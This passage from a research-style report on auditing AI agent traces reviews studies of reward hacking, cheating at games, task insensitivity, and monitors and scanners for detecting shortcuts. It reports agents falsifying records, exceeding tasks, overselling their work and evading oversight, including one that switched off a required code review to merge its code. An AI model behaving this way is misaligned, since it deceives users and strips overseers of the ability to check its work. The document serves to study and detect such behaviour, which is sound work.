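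OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, so the other examples are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing.

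OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came from those that used the message board or showed signs of intrusion. The transcripts can therefore show how agents behaved once they had found the others, but not how many agents with impossible tasks gave up or kept trying honestly.

Agents had falsified parts of some of the records, so the transcripts were not a perfect account of what happened.

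The most awkward limit is that AI did most of the reading. No small team could read that much text in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they missed some errors for a while and expect that others remain. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the reasoning look more innocent than it was. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have caught one.

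These problems affect some conclusions more than others. A few genuine quotations are enough to show that some agents knew they were exceeding their task. The counts of motives are less reliable because they depend on labels that the investigators had no time to check carefully. The finding that agents almost never considered alerting a human is also uncertain, since an AI reader could have missed cases.

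After the incident, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. Eight days later, it reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that it could not yet tell whether two of its agents had misunderstood how important a safeguard was or were inclined to avoid it.

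## Tests that change the task, the context or the run

Reading the traces more closely may never settle OpenAI's question about its two agents, because a trace records what an agent did in one situation. To find out whether the agent acted because of something it had read, a researcher has to change that text and run the agent again.

The invented agent that sped up a sales report by reading a file of yesterday's totals could have left the same trace whether or not the file's date affected its choice. To find out, a researcher could restart it 20 times from the point where it saw the file, then another 20 times with last year's date on the file and everything else the same. Suppose it uses the file with yesterday's date in 18 runs. If it also uses the file with last year's date in 18 runs, the date hardly affects what it does. If it uses that file in only 2, it does take dates into account,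 and it probably thought yesterday's totals were good enough.

Both sets need many runs because a model's output is partly random, so a single rerun could differ by chance. The researcher should also change only one thing between them. If the year-old file were also ten times as long, the agent might be reacting to its length rather than its age.

### Taking the task away

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, removed the task entirely from 400 situations taken from the middle of recorded runs in three simulated environments. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores through text commands, in ScienceWorld it carries out simple experiments, and in WebShop it buys things from an online shop. The researchers replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions. The agent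 could either take its next action or ask the user a question.

All five models tested often responded to "xxxx" by acting, when the obvious response was to ask what it meant. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop.

GPT-5.6 Sol acted more often when the context suggested a next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe, whereas one that has only picked up the phone could take it anywhere. The table gives the share of its responses that were actions. The first column also includes situations that the researchers couldn't assign to either group.

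| Environment | All situations | Next step suggested | Choice still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

Some models acted even though they had noticed that the requirements were missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop, and 920 of those responses acknowledged the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses hardly ever did, but the model also returned very little analysis (a median of 106 characters per response), so the omission is weak evidence that it hadn't noticed.

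Carrying on isn't always a mistake, though. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the goal. Its last action had been to select grey, so it assumed that the user wanted grey curtains and bought them. Grey was probably what the user wanted, because the earlier actions came from a run that had included the real task. Someone taking over a colleague's half-finished order might reason the same way, although they would probably check before paying.

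In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave agents damaged tasks, let them work from start to finish, and scored them on the original goal. In ALFWorld, the damaged version of "put a kettle in the shelf" was "kettle shelf", which is still fairly clear. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked what such tasks meant and succeeded in 90.0% of runs, compared with 94.7% with the full task.

In ScienceWorld, the damage could remove information that the agent couldn't work out, such as which box to choose for each result. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, even though it could have got the full task by asking a relevant question. In 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full task but failed with the damaged one, it asked nothing. The objection therefore explains most of the behaviour in ALFWorld, but in ScienceWorld the model often carried on when the context could not supply the missing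 information.

### Giving the agent a different task

If the researchers replace the task with another complete one, the agent no longer has to guess the goal. Liu and colleagues kept the rest of the context the same and chose new tasks for which the next recorded action would be wrong. For instance, the agent in the recorded run selects blue on a product page, and the new task asks for red. If a model still selects blue, this counts as source-action persistence:

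source-action persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action ÷ all responses

They measured this on 458 pairs of tasks while fine-tuning seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to imitate recorded runs. They trained each model separately for each environment, which gave 21 cases, and persistence rose in 20 of them. In ALFWorld, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B, which was the largest rise.

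Part of the rise could be due to untrained models producing more responses without a valid action, which count as not repeating. But persistence also rose in the same 20 cases between the 20th and the 800th training update, when the models had presumably already learned the format. The final rates are still mostly low, with a median of 15.3%, so the trained models usually didn't repeat the recorded action, though they may not have done what the new task required either.

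Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation can learn to predict a recorded action in two ways. When an agent is standing by a shelf with a book, the model can check whether the task is to put the book there, or it can learn that this is what usually comes next. Both work equally well on the recorded runs, so the model can fit them without using the task.

Their measurements of attention fit this explanation. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. During training, average attention to the task's words fell, while attention to the current observation rose. The models may still have used the task, because later tokens can carry information about it. Liu and colleagues measured attention and persistence on different examples, and they call the link between the two only descriptive.

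They also trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. Its persistence rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. In WebShop, imitation training had slightly reduced the model's persistence. This is some evidence that training on rewards can make an agent less responsive to its task, but it comes from one small model.

An agent can also state the new task correctly and still repeat the old action. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which the agent restates the task before every action. In one test, the model was holding a phone next to a drawer, and the new task was to put two phones in the safe. The model wrote, "Task: put two cellphone in safe", and then put the phone in the drawer. The safe was available, and the researchers confirmed that the task could be completed in seven actions. The agent could have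 taken the phone out again, so this action did not make failure certain. But the test shows that restating the task is poor evidence that the task controls the action.

### Training a model to use its task

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues add a penalty to imitation training. For each recorded response, they calculate the model's prediction error, or loss, with the real task and again with a similar but different task. If the model uses the task, its loss should be higher when the task is wrong. They measure the difference as a ratio:

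*ρ* = loss with the wrong task ÷ loss with the real task

The penalty applies if this ratio falls below its value at the start of training, *ρ*₀:

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log *ρ*₀ − log *ρ*)

Suppose the two losses start at 1.2 and 0.8, so *ρ*₀ is 1.5, and training reduces them to 0.22 and 0.20. The model predicts the recorded response much better, but the ratio has fallen to 1.1, so the task makes less difference to the prediction. The penalty is 0.3 × (log 1.5 − log 1.1), or about 0.09.

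The penalty raised average success on kinds of task not seen in training from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The penalty also reduced persistence. The wrong task has to be similar to the real one for the penalty to help much. When the researchers picked wrong tasks at random, the models succeeded about as often as they did with ordinary training, perhaps because the recorded response was already very unlikely under an unrelated task.

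A reinforcement learning version of the remedy reduced Qwen3-4B's persistence in WebShop from 34.8% to 28.4%, which is still nearly three times the rate before training.

### Knowing the rule and still failing

If agents often succeeded without understanding, many successful agents would be unable to identify the rule they were meant to follow. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 160 tasks, can be used to check this. Some tasks take place on a computer and others use a simulated two-armed robot. Each has an arbitrary rule, such as the order for loading coloured blocks into a box, and the agent learns the rule from a text or a video.

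Each task has three alternative rules that require different behaviour from the same starting point, so an agent that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one of them. Before the agent's first action, the harness asks a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation. The question and answer never enter the real run, so they can't remind the agent of the rule.

On computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of these questions correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the corresponding runs. On robot tasks, it answered 98.0% correctly but succeeded in only 19.6% of runs. Three models took this test on 54 of the tasks, with the rules shown on video. They identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of runs, depending on the model. They answered wrongly and then succeeded in at most 6% of runs.

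The percentages imply that Astra succeeded in about 74 of 162 runs and gave four wrong answers, so at most four of its successes, or about 5%, can have followed a wrong answer. This is strong evidence against a general claim that Astra succeeds without understanding the task.

The evidence is weaker for the other two models because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in only about 16% of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in only about 20%. If 6% of a model's runs were successes after a wrong answer, those runs could make up about a third of its successes. A multiple-choice question is also an easy test, since recognizing the right rule takes less understanding than stating it.

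The benchmark also includes some evidence for the opposite view. In one comparison, the agents watched a video and then worked in either the situation it showed or a new one with the same rule. The average success rate of the four weaker models fell from 84.6% in the familiar situation to 46.2% in the new one. These models had probably succeeded in the familiar situation largely by copying what they saw. In the new situation, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 92.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 84.6%.

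Many of the robot failures had little to do with understanding the task. In one, Astra had identified the order of the blocks and picked up the right one first, but the block didn't settle into place. Astra tried repeatedly to grasp it again, then reported that it couldn't correct the position and gave up. Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it often detected that it had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared the task complete when it wasn't. That may be a failure to understand the situation, even if the agent had identified the rule.

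*ICLWorld* can't rule out that agents succeed at other kinds of task without understanding them. Its rules were written so that an agent could hardly succeed without them. Without a rule, none of the three models tested succeeded in more than 8.1% of computer runs, and none succeeded in any robot run. In a coding task with a faulty verifier, by contrast, an agent can pass without doing what the user wanted.

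### Restarting a run from the middle

Resampling means restarting a run many times from a chosen point to see how often the agent does the same thing. The researchers who gave laboratory agents part of an old run used the same basic idea. Gerson and Aditya used resampling to study why agents cheat. Their two-week project covered three closed models: GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The models played chess or a version of tic-tac-toe (four in a row on a 6-by-6 board) against a strong program. They could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, which let them cheat by tampering with the game. In tic-tac-toe, a model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. It could also buy a hint that revealed the best next move.

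Gerson and Aditya first changed the number of points deducted for a hint. As the deduction grew, all three models bought fewer hints and cheated more. With an 11-point deduction, a player who buys one hint and wins scores −1, the same as a player who loses. The three models almost never bought a hint at that level, but three less capable models, o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS, often did. The models that used the scoring rules better were therefore more likely to cheat at that level, which is the opposite of what one would expect if cheating came from a failure to understand the game.

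However, maximizing points can't fully explain the models' behavior. Cheating doesn't lower the score, so a model that only maximized points would cheat even when hints deducted few points. Gerson and Aditya don't know why the models didn't always cheat.

They also varied the result of a practice game. Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more in the official game after losing the practice game than after winning it. When the models only read the result in the prompt, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and was weaker for GPT-5. A test that only describes an experience in the prompt could therefore miss an effect of the real experience.

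To find which steps led to cheating, Gerson and Aditya restarted o3 immediately before and after each action in four of its runs, 20 times from each point. They counted how many restarts led to a hint and how many to cheating, and calculated:

effect of an action = share of hints when restarting after it − share of hints when restarting before it

The largest effects came when o3 either tried to read the opponent's code or went straight to the practice game. Trying to read the code made cheating more likely. In one run where o3 went straight to the practice game, the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8. This share excludes runs in which o3 neither used hints nor cheated.

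o3 tried to read the code but got only an error message, so it learned nothing about its opponent. The attempt may still have mattered because of the reasoning that came with it. In one case, according to o3's summary, it wanted to avoid hints to maximize its score. The researchers couldn't test whether the reasoning mattered, because they could restart the run between actions but not partway through the model's reasoning.

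These estimates are also noisy. With 20 restarts, a true share of 50% can appear as about 30% to 70%, and the largest of many estimated effects tends to be too high. But the same choice stood out in all four runs, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. For GPT-5, resampling produced no clear pattern. The most influential actions in one run were ordinary steps, such as reading the game's code and starting the practice game.

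OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of these models' reasoning, and outsiders can't inspect the weights. Gerson and Aditya could show that some actions affected what o3 did next, but with this limited access they couldn't establish its motive.

### Letting the agent play again

The practice games suggest that experience can change what an agent does next, but the change may not last. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, studied people and language agents over repeated games, including a small version of Othello. A beginner at Othello often makes the move that flips the most discs, even when it leaves fewer good moves later. The researchers identified positions where this tempting move was clearly worse than the best one, then calculated how often a player chose something better:

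trap avoidance = positions where the player's move beat the tempting one ÷ all such positions

People moved fairly steadily towards better strategies. The agents, which used methods for learning from earlier games, often made erratic gains that didn't last.

A single trap-avoidance score is weak evidence of understanding, because even a player moving at random would often pick a better move than one chosen for being poor. Lasting improvement over many games is better evidence that the player has learned something about how the game works.

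### Changing only the permission

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* tests whether an agent respects a limit by pairing tasks that differ only in how many outside requests the agent may make. The table gives the results for 48 attempts in each condition. The last column counts attempts that broke no rule but used more requests than the smaller allowance permitted.

| Version of the model | Broke a requirement (smaller allowance) | Used the extra requests (larger allowance) |
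|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 68.8% |
| Trained on task reward alone | 75.0% | 100% |
| Trained with the penalty | 8.3% | 93.8% |

The copy trained on task reward alone usually broke a requirement when the limit was low, and always used the extra requests when allowed. Permission made a much bigger difference to the copy trained with the penalty. Because the first column includes any broken requirement, the two columns don't measure exactly the same thing, and the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much permission mattered.

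The test needs both allowances. The larger one shows whether an agent avoids outside requests even when they are permitted, and the smaller one shows whether it ignores limits.

An agent might also learn to react to a familiar phrase without using its meaning. To test this, *Shortcuts and Boundaries* reworded the permission and, in other tests, replaced the single shared allowance with a separate one for each account. The penalised copy still committed fewer profitable violations than either the original or the copy trained on task reward alone, although it had never trained with separate allowances. This makes it less likely that the penalised copy was merely reacting to wording, but the evidence covers only one small model and one kind of limit.

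### Measuring what happens inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for signs of reward hacking in its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes each token. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) did this in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*.

They fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They broke the activations into simpler features, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. For each new answer, their monitor averages the classifier's estimates over the tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

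The researchers then tested the monitor on versions of the models trained on a mix of ordinary and hacking examples. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as correct, and the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier learned which training a model had received, not which of its answers were hacks. Training on hacks might change the activations even when the model doesn't hack. F1 scores can also be high simply because most answers are hacks. If 80% were, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

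The signal was strong early in the Llama model's reasoning and then weakened, while in the Qwen model it grew towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first part of the reasoning might therefore work for one model and fail for another.

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead measure gradients, which here describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. They compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and sort the fingerprints into two groups. They then use a strong language model to decide which group contains the hacks, based on 16 examples from each.

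They tested which responses were hacks by changing the context. In the mathematics and coding tasks, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, then replaced it with a wrong one. In the mathematics problems, they disguised the hint as an ID number. If the model succeeded with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one, they labelled its original response a hack.

On the coding tasks, the fingerprints had an F1 score of about 80%, compared with about 10% for a model that read the written reasoning. On logic puzzles, where another model judged which responses were hacks, the scores were about 80% and 40%. The models that read the reasoning were versions of Qwen2.5, an older model family, so a newer one might do better. Wang and colleagues also found that using fingerprints to help choose training examples reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task.

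The fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the method tends to divide them into two groups of similar size. The researchers tested it on answers to separate problems, not on long agent runs with tools. Only a closed model's developer could use either internal method on it.

Even an accurate detector might not distinguish an agent that knows it is cheating from one that uses a hidden answer because it thinks this is allowed, since both might process the hint in much the same way. To tell them apart, a researcher could explicitly forbid the use of the hint and run the agent again.

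### Which test to use

The right test depends on which part of understanding is in doubt.

| Test | Part of understanding it probes | What could mislead the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the task with "xxxx" | Whether the agent notices that it doesn't know what the user wants | The context may imply the goal |
| Replace the task with a different one | Whether the user's request controls the next action | The agent may try to follow the new task and fail |
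| Ask about the rule before the run | Whether the agent can identify the rule | Recognizing a rule is easier than stating it |
| Change the rule or the demonstrated situation | Whether the agent applies the rule instead of copying or following a habit | The agent may know the rule but lack the skill to carry it out |
| Change the price of honest help | Whether the agent uses the scoring rules in its decisions | The score doesn't reveal its other motives |
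| Restart the run before and after an action | Whether an earlier step affected the outcome | The reasoning attached to the step may matter more than the step itself |
| Repeat a game with tempting bad moves | Whether experience improves the agent's world model | Random moves also avoid many traps |
| Change only the permission | Whether limits control the agent's actions | The agent may react to familiar wording |
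| Measure activations or gradients | None directly; they detect processing associated with reward hacking | The signal may reflect the model's training instead of the particular response |

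## How reliably reviewers find shortcuts in traces

An auditor may not have the time or access to rerun an agent. An auditor with thousands of finished traces also has to find the suspicious ones before testing any. People can read the traces, or a scanner can label them for a given behaviour. A scanner is either a search pattern or a model with a written rubric. Two numbers describe how reliable either kind of reviewer is: the catch rate, which is the share of real shortcuts it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean runs it flags.

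### Search patterns

A search pattern takes very little compute and returns the same result every time it is run on the same trace. In the calendar example, a pattern that flags any change to a test file would catch the agent that changed the expected value from 29 to 28. It would miss the agent that added a special case for 2024, because that agent edited only the function. It would also flag an agent whose user had asked it to correct the tests.

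Even a sensible first screen can miss many shortcuts. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 173,561 short coding runs produced by a small model, Qwen3-8B. When they also judged runs that an initial screen had not picked out, they found another 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. The wider review included failed attempts, emptied test files and very short solutions that passed.

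How well a fixed list of patterns works also depends on the material. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested Wang, Li and colleagues' automated auditor, which looks for known kinds of flaw in benchmark tasks, not in traces. Over five attempts, the auditor found 94% of the exploit routes in a set of twelve closely related tasks, but only 23% of those in the more varied Terminal-Bench 3.

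### Human readers

People can take the user's purpose into account, but they don't always agree. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had three software engineers independently judge the traces for TRACE, a benchmark for testing reviewers. Their agreement on whether a trace contained a hack was 0.776 on a scale called Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

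kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers each call half the traces hacks, they will agree on half of them by chance. A kappa of 0.776 then means that they agree on about 89% of traces. Agreement on the type of hack was slightly higher, with a kappa of 0.820.

Reading traces is also slow. Zheng and colleagues collected more than 31,000 public agent runs and had people give final labels to 456 of them, about 1.5%. The Hugging Face investigators were short of time and had a model do most of the reading. In the runs where Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking, the first attempt typically came 60% of the way through and the first success 76% of the way through, after a good deal of legitimate work. A reader who checked only the opening and the final answer would miss most of the hacking.

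### Model reviewers on TRACE

TRACE contains 517 coding traces, averaging about 26 messages each. Of these traces, 249 are clean, and the rest cover 54 kinds of exploit in four broad groups: gaming the tests, degrading the solution's quality, exploiting context such as leaked answers, and manipulating the environment where the code runs.

In January 2026, Deshpande and colleagues tested six models as reviewers. GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged traces one at a time and 63% when it compared several. The paper's introduction describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but its methods section defines the measure as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for finding hacks and for recognizing clean runs.

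On the full set of traces, a reviewer could score 63% by catching only about 35% of the hacks with no false alarms, or by catching 63% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 37% of the clean runs. A reviewer that called every trace clean would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result.

In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged only real hacks but missed most of the hacks present. Its score rose by 34 percentage points, the largest gain of any model, when it reviewed traces in groups of ten.

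### Why comparison helps

A model that reviews a single trace can judge it only against its own standard of normal work. If it reviews several traces together, it can detect, for example, that most agents made the slow code faster while one only raised the time limit.

In one task that Zheng and colleagues studied, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent analysed the records, while another found the hidden answers online, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks. The second agent's answers looked fine on their own, but the download is hard to miss when a reviewer compares the two traces.

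The results on TRACE fit this explanation. Models got much better at naming the type of hack when the group grew from one trace to five, and gained less from five to ten. They also did better when more of the group was clean, which gave them more normal work to compare against. But a group of traces might also improve results by lowering a cautious model's threshold for flagging something, and Claude Opus 4.5 had plenty of room to flag more.

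### Form and meaning

Models were much better at identifying hacks that are visible in the form of the code. They scored between 0.6 and 0.95 at naming the right type when the hack was a change to tests or code aimed at particular test cases, and between 0 and 0.4 when it was leaked information, misuse of tools or manipulation of style. These scores cover only traces that the model had already flagged, so they don't directly measure how many hacks of each type it missed.

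The sales report script shows why a shortcut is harder to find when it depends on what the user asked for. The code that reads the saved totals is ordinary and well formed, and it is a shortcut only because the user wanted today's totals. An edited test is suspicious by itself, but here a reviewer has to connect an instruction at the start of the trace with a date in a log several steps later.

When Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the reviewers' reasoning, they found that models often cleared a trace because the user in it had accepted the work. The models also tended to excuse an agent that was open about what it was doing, or to treat a hack as merely bad engineering. Neither the user's acceptance nor the agent's openness is good evidence that a run is clean, because the user may have missed the problem and the Hugging Face agents wrote openly about exceeding their task. Deshpande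 and colleagues report that people did well on both kinds of hack, although the engineers rejected more proposed examples in the subjective categories.

Model reviewers can be very consistent when shortcuts have an obvious form. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the shortcuts on test problems with editable tests involved changing the tests, and the judge received a comparison of the original and final tests. A second model agreed with the judge on 95.9% of 107,035 runs. People helped by a model agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of a sample of 305.

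Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. Despite their low scores, the three best models on TRACE agreed with one another 90.9% of the time, about as often as repeated runs of a single model did (90.1%). A second model may therefore catch few of the hacks that the first one missed.

Reviewers also need a clear definition of what they are looking for. An agent that deletes a test and still fails has attempted a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on successful exploits and found that these detectors were poor at recognizing attempts when agents could edit the tests. Some ranked attempted shortcuts below clean runs more often than above them.

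### Synthetic traces and real ones

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the TRACE traces, including the users' messages and the tool results, so none of them come from an agent doing a real job. When the same model reviewed the traces, it missed most of the hacks. The researchers had asked for subtle hacks and for clean runs that would take some effort to recognize as clean. Real traces probably contain a larger share of obvious hacks and obviously clean runs, so the catch rates and false-alarm rates from TRACE may not hold elsewhere.

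There is little evidence on how well newer reviewers would do. *RH-Detect* (2026) makes TRACE part of a larger benchmark, but its reviewers include small, cheap models such as GPT-5 Nano and Qwen Flash, so its results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would perform. This kind of review has become cheap, and testing one reviewer cost less than $5.

Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task, transcript and outcome of each benchmark run, and it judged 36% of runs correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. The sample was small, but the result is reason enough for an auditor to test a model reviewer before trusting it.

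Reviewers miss some shortcuts partly because transcripts leave things out. In one task, an agent had to write a program that makes a simulated robot walk, jump and run. The agent added a function that rewrote the robot's description to make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent only edited the file it was supposed to write, and the tampering happened later, when the verifier ran that file. A reviewer could catch this only by reading the code and realizing that the robot's weight was part of the challenge.

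Zheng and colleagues' own system adds records from the benchmark's infrastructure, such as which files reached the verifier and where the reward came from. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. Of the 60 runs with a deliberate exploit, it caught 50, left 8 undecided and wrongly cleared the agent in 2, though it still marked both tasks as vulnerable. The transcript-only test used a different sample, so the gap between 36% and 96% doesn't precisely measure what the records add. A full audit costs $5 to $10 per run.

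### Labelling each step

A reviewer can label what the agent does at each step instead of asking whether the whole trace contains a shortcut. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* provides a vocabulary of 10 broad actions (such as planning, evaluating and executing), 46 narrower ones and 120 specific categories. A model attaches each label to a quotation from the trace, so a person can check the label.

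The labels for the agent that submitted a software repair it couldn't test form a sequence: concluding success, planning a check, recognizing a limit and submitting. Researchers can search other traces for the same pattern. In 32 further runs, an agent recognized such a limit and then submitted in 4 of the 16 that failed and 1 of the 16 that succeeded. These counts are too small to show that the pattern predicts failure. If it were equally common in both groups, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

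There is also limited evidence that the vocabulary is reliable. Two people independently labelled 20 sentences, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones, but the sentences came from research papers, which are much tidier than traces.

The sequence of labels also doesn't show whether the agent did anything wrong, because submitting an untested repair is reasonable if the agent tells the user it is untested.

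### Real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examines 8,600 real coding sessions, in part to find out whether agents tell their users such things. Zhang works at Transluce, which makes software for analysing agents' traces. About 5,000 of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

The study looked for two behaviours. "Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. Under the rubric, an agent that admits a gap avoids this label only if it names the specific gap. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check or review without permission. In one example, an agent needed an approving review to merge its code into a project's main version. It switched off the requirement, merged the code and switched the requirement back on.

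| Behaviour | SWE-chat: any case | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce: any case | Transluce: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to severe cases in the public sessions. A case counted as severe if the conduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code to production. The gap between 34.7% and 1.8% shows how much a reported rate can depend on the rubric's threshold.

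Claude Opus 5 labelled the sessions. To check the rubrics, the team ran them on 100 random sessions, read cases the model had marked as severe, and compared its labels with a small set of their own. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every severe case, argued as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent, and decided whether to keep the label. The team read the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the rubrics.

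These checks are good at removing false alarms from the severe cases, as the team intended. They do much less to find severe cases that Opus missed, because Sol reviewed only what Opus had flagged. Transluce acknowledges that lies of omission were hard to spot, since the reviewer has to search the whole transcript to establish that something is missing. The rubric also required the model to treat unclear cases as not severe. The 2% figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but the study gives no error rates to show by how much.

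The figures may not represent other users either. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from one person's sessions, perhaps because that person had set explicit rules for reviewing code. Many other sessions had no review for the agent to evade.

### Correcting a count

An auditor who knows a scanner's error rates can correct the number of shortcuts it reports. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs contain a shortcut, and that a scanner catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. It flags 35 of the runs with shortcuts and 19 of the 950 clean runs, so it reports 54 shortcuts and misses 15 real ones.

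The total of 54 is close to the true count only because the false alarms happen to offset the missed shortcuts. If the 1,000 runs contained a different number of shortcuts, the same scanner's total would be much further off.

| Real shortcuts | Runs flagged | Real shortcuts among them | Shortcuts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 | 54 | 35 | 15 |
| 200 | 156 | 140 | 60 |

The flagged runs are a mixture of caught shortcuts and false alarms:

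share flagged = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.054 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.05, or 50 runs in 1,000. The formula gives the number of shortcuts but doesn't show which 15 the scanner missed or which 19 clean runs it flagged.

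### Error rates from the wrong data

To use the formula, an auditor has to measure the scanner's error rates on traces that people have labelled. The correction still works if those traces contain a different share of shortcuts from the new ones, as long as the scanner's error rates are the same on both (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025).

Suppose the auditor measures the false-alarm rate on clean traces written to look suspicious, like those in TRACE, and gets 5% instead of 2%. The corrected rate is then (0.054 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05), or about 0.6%, which suggests 6 shortcuts when there are really 50. With a measured false-alarm rate of 6%, the corrected rate is negative. An error in the catch rate changes the result less here. If the labelled shortcuts were unusually easy to catch and the scanner caught 90% of them, the corrected rate would be 3.9%.

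Using too few labelled traces can cause the same problem. A scanner with a 2% false-alarm rate has more than a one-in-three chance of flagging none of 50 clean traces, and the auditor might then conclude that it never raises false alarms.

Comparing two models is riskier still, because a reviewer may judge one model's work more accurately than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this when models marked answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The correction formula divides by this difference, and dividing by 0.09 makes any error about eleven times larger. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

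The same thing could happen with cheating rates. Suppose an old model and a new one both take shortcuts in 5% of runs, but the new one writes less about what it is doing. The scanner catches 70% of the old model's shortcuts and 35% of the new model's, with a false-alarm rate of 2% for both. It flags 5.4% of the old model's runs and about 3.7% of the new model's. An auditor who corrects both figures with the old model's error rates will get 5% and 2.4%, and will conclude that cheating has halved when it hasn't changed. This is a practical concern because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour harder to detect from its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

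A scanner that flags nothing gives the auditor even less information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model reviewer for agents that handle customers' transactions. It recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one set of conversations it reported no defects. The formula can't give a useful estimate from zero reported defects. The one-in-five figure doesn't help, because it measures the share of defect patterns the reviewer recognizes, while the formula needs the share of individual cases it catches. Someone had to read the conversations to find out how many defects there were.

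## How to audit a set of traces

An audit needs a scanner with known error rates, but the auditor also has to choose the question, make sure the logs contain enough to answer it, and decide how to count runs in which the agent took a shortcut.

### Why a score needs its traces

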